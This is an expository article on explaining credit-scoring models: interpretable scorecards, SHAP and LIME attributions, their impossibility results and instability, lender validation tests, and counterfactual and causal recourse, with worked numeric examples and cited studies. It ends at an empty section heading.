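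Another way to keep a model intelligible is a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. With such a constraint on missed payments, for example, an additional missed payment can never improve an applicant's score. Lenders often apply these constraints to gradient boosting, a method that adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The software rejects any split that would violate the constraint.

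The constraint makes it safe to write "too many missed payments" instead of "missed payments". It does not make the formula readable, because the trees may still combine inputs in complicated ways. A constraint also does harm where risk is U-shaped, as FinRegLab points out for the total amount of credit someone has.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce AUC on five public datasets. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the two largest datasets, constraints lowered AUC by 0.1% to 0.2% on average. The largest drop was 2.4%, on a set of Polish company accounts where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 inputs. The error in the predicted probabilities there rose by about 13%, which matters more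 to a lender that compares those probabilities with a threshold. Koklev concludes that constraints reduce performance most on smaller datasets with many constrained inputs, though this conclusion rests largely on the Polish data. The smallest dataset, with only four constrained inputs, showed no clear loss.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one person in ten, recipients can't tell whether their own explanations are correct. The organisation also has to troubleshoot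 two models instead of one.

This argument is strongest against explanations that come from a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first. FinRegLab reports that some lenders tried this early on, and says nobody should now use it for adverse action notices. Newer methods query the lender's actual model, so they don't necessarily fail in the way Rudin describes, though they have other problems.

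Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, which describes most credit data. This matters because most defenders of opaque models appeal to accuracy. Evidence for her view includes a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

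Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. If that set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can understand. This isn't guaranteed for any particular dataset, and Rudin admits that finding such a model can take a lot of computing and expertise.

Recent results on credit data are mixed. On the Lending Club loans, Schwartz and colleagues found an AUC of 0.674 for the explainable boosting machine, 0.669 for XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) and 0.665 for logistic regression, the method behind traditional scorecards. They did not tune the models extensively, but the two readable models clearly lost little or no predictive performance compared with XGBoost.

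Other datasets show bigger gaps. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.734 for logistic regression and 0.792 for a neural network on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Out of 100 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the neural network would rank about six more correctly than logistic regression. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports nearly the same difference on Taiwanese credit card data, where logistic regression reached about 0.719 and XGBoost 0.775.

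These gaps are too large to dismiss, since a less accurate model will tend to refuse more people who would have repaid. But they measure the accuracy lost by choosing logistic regression, which is among the least flexible readable models. A lender would need to test additive models with learned curves before concluding that it had to give up readability.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. The best average results came from recent tabular foundation models, a type of model that did not exist when Rudin wrote. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, most of them artificial. A lender feeds in its past borrowers along with the new applicants, and the network outputs predictions without further training. The lender gets no formula for its portfolio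 that anyone could read. These models' advantage was greatest for small datasets and those with few defaults, so a lender launching a new product would have more to gain than one with a million old loans. Baesens and colleagues also note that studies of interpretable methods often find little loss of accuracy.

Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems the better place to start, because the performance gap between the two kinds of model varies so much between datasets. A ban would force someone to decide whether a 0.005 difference in AUC counts as "equally well", and outsiders currently rarely have the figures.

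Kanziga and colleagues try to avoid the choice by adding a boosted correction to a logistic scorecard. For each person, they compute the scorecard's share of the prediction by dividing its probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. If the scorecard gives 0.40 and the correction is 0.04, the share is 0.91 and the scorecard accounts for nearly all of the prediction. If the scorecard gives 0.05, the same correction lowers the share to 0.56, and they class the prediction as driven by machine learning.

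They lacked suitable data on defaults, so they tested the method on survey data from four East African countries, predicting who had a bank account. Rural people were in the opaque class more often than urban people, by 18 percentage points, and people with at most primary education more often than the better educated, by 32 points. Part of these differences may be an artefact, since the share is automatically lower for anyone whom the scorecard gives a low probability. Still, a lender using such a hybrid could give its clearest reasons to its most privileged applicants.

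### Accurate reasons and the causes of default

A lender can know its formula exactly and still not know why people default, partly because inputs tend to be correlated. Suppose most of the lender's past borrowers had about one enquiry for every 40 points of utilisation. A formula that left out enquiries and had a utilisation coefficient of 0.04 instead of 0.03 would predict almost as well as the original. It would give the example applicant the same log-odds as before, −3.0 + 3.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. But her contributions relative to the average applicant would now be 1.6 for utilisation, 0.7 for history and 0 for enquiries.

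Two lenders using these two formulas would refuse her at the same probability and send her accurate notices, yet only one notice could mention enquiries. Whether enquiries help cause default does not depend on which formula a lender picks. Rudin sees the abundance of good models as an advantage, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them. That choice also partly determines the reasons the applicant is given. FinRegLab adds that developers of traditional models often pick one or two of several similar inputs, such as different measures of a person's highest card limit, without really understanding what risk each one captures. They seldom document the ones they left out.

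Sudjianto and Burakov propose a way to measure how much an input adds once the lender knows everything else about the applicant. Suppose 10% of people with the same other characteristics default, and also considering this applicant's card use raises the figure to 20%. Her odds of default go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so her card use supplies ln 2.25, or about 0.81, units of evidence. If a file records the same missed payment twice, each record supplies zero because the other already contains the information. A scorecard could split the points between the two records in any proportion without changing anyone's score. The measure shows which inputs carry new information about default, but Sudjianto and Burakov caution that it doesn't describe what would happen if the applicant paid down her balance.

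An input can also stand in for something the lender does not observe. The CFPB gives the age of an applicant's car as an example of a reason that may puzzle her. It might predict default because people with little savings tend to keep old cars. If so, buying a newer car on credit would improve her score but leave her less able to repay.

Inputs may also stand in for membership of a social group. Alcarva's logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, but a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group received favourable decisions at 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group. For the neural network, the ratio was 0.58. Reading the coefficients could not have revealed this disparity, because it depends on how the inputs are distributed between the groups. Giving some past cases more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by about 0.011.

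Such a disparity does not show that the model uses ethnicity. Rudin describes this mistaken inference in the debate over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a tool that used only those two could produce a similar pattern. It would be false to tell a defendant that such a tool had based their score on race, even if race predicted the scores well.

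## Feature attributions for complex models

A lender that scores applicants with boosted trees or a neural network can't read the reasons for a score from a short formula. The model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one can depend on the values of many others. Software can still test the model by changing an applicant's inputs and recording how the output changes, then summarize the results as a feature attribution. FinRegLab reports that lenders increasingly use Shapley values for this, often through the open-source library SHAP.

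### How SHAP divides up a score

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the underlying idea in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Here the players are the inputs, and they divide the gap between the applicant's output and a reference output. The averaging over two orders in the previous section is the simplest case. With n inputs, the calculation starts with none of the applicant's values known and reveals them one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in output when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

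φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the values of those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 if i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two inputs that could come before i if i comes second, and 1/3 if i comes last.

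In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved that, among explanations that assign each input a number and add these up, only the Shapley formula has three properties. Local accuracy means that the numbers sum to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the reference output. Missingness means that an input that counts as absent gets zero. Consistency means that if an input raises the output at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other inputs are known, its attribution in the second is at least as large.

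Other lists of axioms overlap with this one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) calls local accuracy "completeness". It also includes symmetry, which gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values, and linearity, which requires the attributions for the sum of two models to equal the sum of the attributions for each model.

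For a linear model, the formula reduces to b × (x − mean), which is the subtraction from the previous section with the average applicant as the reference point. The example applicant's contributions of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.7 relative to the average applicant are therefore her SHAP values. A complex model takes more work, because 20 inputs already form over a million sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples some of the sets, queries the model on each and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. A set of s inputs gets the weight

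(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 20 inputs, a set containing one input has a weight of 0.05 and a set containing ten has a weight of about one millionth, so the regression relies most on sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. According to FinRegLab, lenders often prefer methods built for their type of model. They use a SHAP variant designed for trees with XGBoost, and Integrated Gradients with neural networks. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference point to the applicant.

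The uniqueness proof assumes that v, the model's output when only some inputs are known, has already been defined. The choice of definition can determine which reasons an applicant receives.

### Two ways to leave an input out

A credit model usually can't run with half its inputs blank, so attribution software has to fill them in. It can draw the missing values from the whole reference population, which breaks their correlations with the known inputs, or only from people who share the applicant's known values, which preserves those correlations. If an applicant is known to use 80% of her card limit but her number of enquiries is missing, the first method draws from everyone's enquiry counts. The second draws from those of other heavy card users, who may well have more enquiries. The two methods agree only if the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive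 Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods.

Janzing and colleagues use a tiny model to show the difference between attribution methods that break the correlation between inputs and methods that preserve it. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, which are always equal in the data and take each value half the time. It outputs the first input and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. A method that breaks the correlation assigns 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second. A method that preserves it assigns 0.25 to each, because the first input can be inferred from the second.

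An attribution that breaks correlations between features therefore describes how the model's output responds when an input is changed, while one that preserves them describes what a person could infer about the output from learning that input's value. Regulation B requires a lender to describe the factors it actually scored, so only the first kind is safe for an adverse action notice. With the second kind, a lender could cite enquiries as a reason even though its formula left them out.

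The first kind also has a drawback, because mixing one person's values with another's can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model was not trained on anyone like that, yet its outputs for such cases count towards the attribution.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether Shapley values should break or preserve correlations between inputs depends on the purpose. They fitted a logistic regression to Lending Club loans and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten top-ranked inputs with their averages, one after another. Following the correlation-breaking ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default far more. This was almost bound to happen, because for a linear model that ranking orders inputs by exactly how much the log-odds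 fall when each moves to its average. The test still confirms that the correlation-preserving ranking would direct applicants to inputs that matter less to the model.

The ranking reversed when Chen and colleagues wanted to learn which inputs affect an outcome in the world. They simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick only a few from each group of correlated inputs. The correlation-preserving values identified more of the 40 genes. These values could also help an auditor find a sensitive attribute that a model uses indirectly through correlated inputs, though Chen and colleagues note other ways to do this.

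Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in a way that preserves correlations between inputs, but estimated it as if the inputs were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the estimate is right and the definition wrong, and warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP by following the definition more closely. Two lenders who both say they use SHAP may therefore be computing different quantities.

### LIME and its neighbourhood

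Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, which imitates the complex model with a simple one, but only near the person concerned. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the lender's model, z is an altered version of the applicant, and z′ is a simplified description of z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the real applicant x grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω penalises complexity, typically by limiting how many inputs g may use. In practice, the software generates a few thousand altered applicants, gets the model's output for each, selects a few inputs and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the explanation.

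The mathematics does not determine σ, and the choice of σ can reverse an explanation. The U-shaped utilisation curve from the previous section falls from 0.8 at 0% to 0.2 at 30%, then rises to 2.4 at 80%. If the curve is straight between these points, a narrow neighbourhood gives an applicant at 15% a slope of −0.02 per percentage point. A neighbourhood that gives equal weight to everyone from 0% to 80% produces a slope of about +0.02. The lender would conclude that she uses her card too little if it chose the narrow neighbourhood, and too much if it chose the wide one.

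Random sampling is another source of instability, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it, but in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also got more stable results with SHAP, and notes that LIME's user has to choose how many inputs the simple model may use.

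LIME and SHAP can differ even without noise, because LIME's coefficient is a slope, while a SHAP value is a distance from a reference output. If a change to the model raises everyone's risk in a neighbourhood equally, LIME's regression can absorb the increase in its constant and leave the coefficients unchanged. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* replaced exact ages with age bands and compared the change in each person's age attribution with the change in their predicted probability. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP and about 0.10 for LIME. These results fit this explanation, but the experiment could not rule out that LIME's noise was hiding a real effect.

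Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model curves sharply even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The software can report how well the regression fits the altered applicants, so a lender can see when this happens.

### One attribution, three different models

A hypothetical lender's model gives most applicants a default probability of 0.10. The probability rises by 0.30 only when an applicant has both high utilisation and a short credit history. An applicant with both gets 0.40, which is above the lender's threshold of 0.20, so the lender refuses her. The reference point is someone with low utilisation and a long history.

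Adding her utilisation first leaves the output at 0.10, and adding her history then raises it by 0.30. In the other order, her history changes nothing and her utilisation raises the output by 0.30. Each input's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, 0.15. Yet changing either input alone would lower the output by the full 0.30 and get her approved.

Two quite different models would give her the same attribution:

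| When the model adds risk | Shapley values | Her probability if one input changes | If both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 if both problems are present | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.10 (approved) | 0.10 (approved) |
| 0.15 for each problem | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.25 (refused) | 0.10 (approved) |
| 0.30 if at least one is present | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.40 (refused) | 0.10 (approved) |

The Shapley values correctly divide the gap between her and the reference applicant in all three cases. A US notice that listed utilisation and length of history would be accurate for each model. But she can't tell from the two numbers whether paying down her card would be enough, make no difference, or help only if she also waited several years. Someone who subtracts 0.15 from 0.40 gets the right answer only for the second model.

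The reference point matters here too. Under the first model, if the lender compares her with someone who also has a short history but has low utilisation, utilisation gets the full 0.30 and history gets nothing. That comparison explains only why she was refused when this other person was not.

LIME's coefficients for the first model depend on how it weights the four combinations of the two inputs. If the weights are equal, each coefficient is 0.15. A smaller σ gives relatively less weight to the combination in which both inputs differ from hers, which moves the coefficients towards 0.30, the effect of changing one input alone. A user who chooses a smaller σ therefore gets closer to finding what would have changed the decision, but may not realise that the choice of σ determined the answer.

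### What no attribution can guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed that this problem holds more generally, for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their theorem concerns using an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves for inputs close to a given person's, for example whether raising one input increases or decreases the output. Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably a test detects each hypothesis when it is true. If a test ignores the model and guesses, the two add up to 1. They proved that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no test based only on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

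The proof keeps the model fixed near the person and changes it further away. Because a complete attribution depends on outputs at the reference point, these distant changes can give the input any attribution without affecting the model's behaviour near the person. The U-shaped curve shows how this can mislead a lender. The curve is at 0.5 for 15% utilisation and 0.2 for 30%. An applicant at 15% therefore has a contribution of +0.3 relative to someone at 30%, even though using her card slightly more would lower her risk.

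The theorem concerns guarantees across every model in the class, so a particular model may behave better. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which attributions recover local behaviour exactly. With a monotonic constraint, the lender also knows which way each constrained input pushes the output. The lender still doesn't know whether a small change would have any effect, because a monotonic curve can be flat around the applicant and steep elsewhere.

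Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all, usually within a tenth of the input's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but they failed in many other cases, and users could not have known in advance which method would work.

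These results are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues, who moved inputs all the way to their averages. SHAP values describe the distance to a reference point, so they are more useful for large moves towards it than for small steps. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond to small changes, with no false alarms. Making that many queries is feasible for a lender that runs its own model, but not for an applicant.

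An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs evidence that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods can't provide this. It is the source of the German argument that SmarterArticles reported. The paper starts from a case that favours the explanation. LIME shows that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely, and the applicant objects that this makes no sense. If she is right and LIME's regression fits well enough, the model's probability is wrong for her or a similar applicant. But LIME's coefficient is calculated from the model's outputs for many altered versions of her application, and the errors may all be in those, so her own probability could be exactly right.

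Most models make errors somewhere, so evidence of such an error gives the lender little reason to reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues find the same limit for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the decision almost never changes, such as "utilisation above 70%". If an anchor conflicts with a correct human rule, this can prove that some nearby decision is wrong, but not that the applicant's is. They consider Shapley values even less suitable, including a version that uses counterfactuals as reference points, because Shapley values rely heavily on the model's outputs for people very unlike the applicant.

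Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a rejection. The simplest is proof that the lender had wrong data and would have approved the applicant with the correct values. The second is relevant information that the model has no input for. The third is disagreement among retrained models. If the lender trains 100 equally well-supported models and 30 of them approve the applicant, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. A model chosen at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. An attribution does not show this figure. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to try other values in the model themselves.

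### Disagreement between methods and between models

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" for cases where attribution methods explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between their explanations. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports similar disagreement for one credit model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but the input LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Because a notice has room for about four reasons, the choice of method could change which reasons it lists.

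Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which attribution method is correct, because the methods make different assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent, what to compare the person with, or which cases count as nearby. Their survey concludes that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, so anyone who publishes an attribution should state them. On this view, much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. This is a fair defense of the methods, but it leaves a lender free to choose the one whose result suits it. Sarpong and Commey also note that people can deliberately manipulate attributions while barely changing the predictions.

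Even a single method can rank inputs differently after the lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair of inputs). Equally good models can rely differently on correlated inputs, as the two formulas in the previous section did. If two such models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, any stable ranking that orders the pair must be wrong about one of the models. The proof checker Lean has verified this core argument.

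Their example is a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. They say that when the model is retrained 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the ratio first in the rest. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that a lender's notice can change solely because of randomness in training. But they mainly study an input's importance across a whole population, and the reasons for one applicant may be more or less stable. The notice can also be accurate despite this instability, since it only has to describe the model the lender used. Instability is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the reasons as facts about credit risk, or who uses SHAP to check whether a model discriminates through proxies. Caraker and colleagues show that such a check may reach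 opposite conclusions depending on the random seed.

They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1% and reports interchangeable inputs as ties. But the averages describe the whole group of models. If only one of them refused the applicant, her explanation would be stable but would not explain that decision. A lender could avoid this by basing the decision on the group's average score.

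### How lenders can check their attributions

Defenders of attribution methods reply that a lender can settle the contested choices in advance and then test the results. FinRegLab's framework makes this case in detail and presents variation between tools as normal and manageable. That view suits the banks that helped write the framework, but the framework also describes tests that a tool can fail.

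One precaution is to use the same reference population for everyone. This stops the lender from choosing a convenient comparison for each person and makes the reasons given to two refused applicants comparable, but it doesn't show that the population was the right one. Many SHAP tools default to a random sample of the data used to develop the model, so a lender that wants to compare refused applicants with approved ones has to change the default.

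Lenders also group related inputs. In FinRegLab's example, an applicant has four inputs that record missed payments on bank and shop cards over 30 and 90 days, with Shapley values of 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Two utilisation inputs, her unsecured debt and a bankruptcy have 0.10 each. Without grouping, all four reasons on a four-reason notice would be missed card payments. With grouping, the notice lists missed payments (0.70), utilisation (0.20), unsecured debt (0.10) and bankruptcy (0.10). Shapley values keep their meaning when added together, which is not true of every method's values. Some lenders instead use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that treats related inputs as a group from the start.

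Grouping removes much of the instability that Caraker and colleagues describe, since it no longer matters which of four similar inputs a model relied on. It works less well for income and the debt-to-income ratio, because an applicant may need to know whether the problem was her earnings or her debts, and a shared heading would hide this. FinRegLab warns that correlation alone does not justify grouping, and suggests that lenders may prefer to leave such ratios out of complex models.

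A lender can check stability by repeating the explanation, or by seeing whether similar applicants get similar reasons. Caraker and colleagues offer a statistical test that flags unstable pairs of inputs after at least five retrainings. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes an index that gives more stable explanations higher scores. On a German credit dataset, LIME's explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, and 0.64 for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting. LIME scored lower than SHAP throughout. The index could help a lender choose between models of similar accuracy, but stability doesn't prove faithfulness, since a tool that gave "card utilisation" as the main reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

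Changing the inputs is a more direct test of faithfulness. FinRegLab and economists at Stanford used this test in an earlier evaluation of explanation tools for credit models. They altered the inputs each tool identified and measured how far, and in which direction, the applicant's score moved. Many tools based on SHAP did well and others did not, so FinRegLab advises lenders to validate their own combination of model, tool and settings.

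The framework adapts this test to grouped reasons. The lender takes one of a refused applicant's reasons and replaces all the inputs behind it with those of an applicant chosen at random from among the best. It then scores her again and checks that her score has improved and the reason has dropped down her list. It repeats this with other good applicants to get an average improvement. It then does the same for reasons that were not on the notice, which should produce smaller improvements. In FinRegLab's example, removing the missed payments takes that reason off the notice and moves utilisation to the top.

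FinRegLab concedes that this does not give perfect ground truth, because several inputs may express the same risk. Under the first model in the table, replacing either input lowers the applicant's probability by 0.30, twice its Shapley value, and both reasons pass. Under the third, replacing either input alone changes nothing, so both reasons fail the test, although together they account for the entire refusal. Replacing both at once would reveal their joint effect. A lender with 20 possible reasons would have to test 190 pairs to be sure of finding every such case, and groups of three as well if three reasons can substitute for one another.

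## Counterfactual explanations

A lender can also search for changes to an application that would have led its model to approve it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what those changes are. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This explanation doesn't require her to understand the model or the lender to disclose it. The EU's Court of Justice later suggested much the same kind of explanation in the CK judgment.

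### The search for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered applicant x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the model, y′ is the target output (such as a probability just under the threshold) and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the applicant. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

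The distance has to make a percentage point of utilisation comparable with a year of credit history. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how widely people differ on it. A change therefore counts for less if people vary a lot on that input. Suppose the deviations among the example lender's applicants are 20 points of utilisation, 1 enquiry and 5 years of history.

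| Change that gets her approved | New log-odds | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 80% to 37% | −1.39 | 43/20 = 2.15 |
| Enquiries from 2 to 0, and utilisation to 63% | −1.41 | 2/1 + 17/20 = 2.85 |
| History from 3 to 16 years | −1.40 | 13/5 = 2.60 |

All three statements are true of the model, and the search would return the first. If the other people in the data were different, the deviation for credit history could be 8 years instead of 5, even with the same applicant and model. The third distance would then fall to about 1.6, the search would return the third statement, and the lender would in effect tell her to wait 13 years before reapplying.

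A distance that adds up squared changes tends to spread the changes over all the inputs. With the same deviations, it would give about 60% utilisation, 1.3 enquiries and just over 7 years of history, but the number of enquiries must be whole. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race, coded as 0 or 1. The search set race to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced it to be 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for white students did not change race. So a counterfactual that leaves an input unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores it.

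### Who picks the counterfactual

Several counterfactuals are usually true, and the lender normally chooses which to give the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that this gives the lender a great deal of power, which it may use paternalistically at best and for its own benefit at worst. For instance, a lender that sells debt-consolidation loans would gain from telling people to reduce their card balances. Even a well-meaning lender can't tell which change is easiest for an applicant unless it finds out more about her life, which would take away some of her privacy.

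One answer is to give her several options. Wachter and colleagues recommend this, and *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) treats the task as a search for a varied set of valid alternatives. But Barocas and colleagues point out that enough counterfactuals will reveal the model. In the example, anyone who knows that the model is linear can draw a plane through the three points in the table and work out, up to rounding, which applicants the lender accepts.

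Another answer is to choose by what the applicant can change. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) scores each input by the probability that a randomly chosen feasible change to it would get the person approved. If the example applicant could move her utilisation to any other whole percentage, 38 of the 100 possible values would get her approved, so utilisation scores 0.38. Enquiries score zero because she would be refused even with no enquiries. When a boosted-tree model refused one person, only two inputs, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could have changed the outcome. Someone still has to decide which changes are feasible, but a lender can write those rules in advance and apply them to everyone.

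### What rerunning the model can establish

Anyone with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual by entering 37% utilisation, leaving the other inputs unchanged and seeing whether the probability is below 0.20. Unlike an attribution, this check doesn't depend on a reference population or a method for filling in missing inputs. It also distinguishes the three models in the previous section that gave the same Shapley values, because each responds differently when one input changes.

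This is about as strong as evidence about a model gets, but it covers only the point tested. Suppose the lender replaces the straight line for utilisation with the U-shaped curve from earlier, and a similar applicant has three enquiries. Based on the nearest counterfactual, she is advised to reduce her utilisation to 41%. If she pays off the card and stops using it, her log-odds come to −1.3, a probability of about 0.21, and the lender refuses her even though she reduced her utilisation further than advised. It would have been better to advise her to keep it between 5% and 41%.

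The rerun also has to include any fixed rules that the lender applies alongside the model, such as one against recent bankruptcies.

An applicant can't run these checks herself. Wachter and colleagues suggest an interface through which individuals or outside auditors could request counterfactuals automatically. They add that the lender must either compute the counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model.

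### Changing an input and acting in the world

A counterfactual that changes one input assumes the others stay the same, which is easy to arrange in software but often impossible in life. If the example applicant pays her card down to 37% with a loan from another lender, that application adds a third enquiry to her file, her probability becomes 0.27, and the lender refuses her again. If she instead takes two years to pay it down, applies for nothing else, and the lender stops counting her old enquiries as recent, she will have 5 years of history and no enquiries. She would then need to reduce her utilisation only to 70%, a cut of 10 points rather than the 43 in the counterfactual.

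Barocas and colleagues make the same point about income and length of employment. An applicant who reaches the income the lender named by changing jobs may still be refused, because the new job resets her length of employment. If she waits for a raise in her current job, a smaller increase may be enough.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for the action that requires the least effort instead of the most similar hypothetical applicant who would be approved. Their method needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each input depends on the others. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank falls short by $25,000. The usual counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

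But suppose people save 30% of their salary. On her $75,000 salary, that predicts savings of $22,500, and she has $2,500 more. The calculation treats this extra $2,500 as particular to her and keeps it fixed when her salary changes. With a salary of $85,000, her balance becomes 30% of that plus $2,500, or $28,000, and her total becomes $225,000. A $10,000 raise is therefore enough, because it also increases her savings.

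Karimi and colleagues also separate inputs that can't change, such as race, from those that can change only through something else. A person can't change her credit score directly, for example, but it may rise if she saves more. Using German credit data, they compared advice taken straight from counterfactuals with the causal method's advice for 50 people whom the model had rated as risky. Following the counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. For one man, the nearest counterfactual was being six years older, while the causal method recommended waiting a year and borrowing $800 less.

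These reductions are real only if the causal model is right. Karimi and colleagues fitted theirs with linear regressions, and measured each change by its size relative to the input's range, which may have little to do with the effort it takes. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong causal model can recommend actions that don't work. One of its remedies is to estimate an action's effect on people similar to the applicant, which relies less on the causal model than predicting the exact effect on her.

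Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out of their counterfactual explanations. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that counterfactuals can help find mistakes in the data without them. They are right about this use, because correcting a wrong record changes nothing else on an applicant's file. A simple counterfactual is a poor guide mainly when the applicant has to change her actual circumstances.

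### When the lender updates its model

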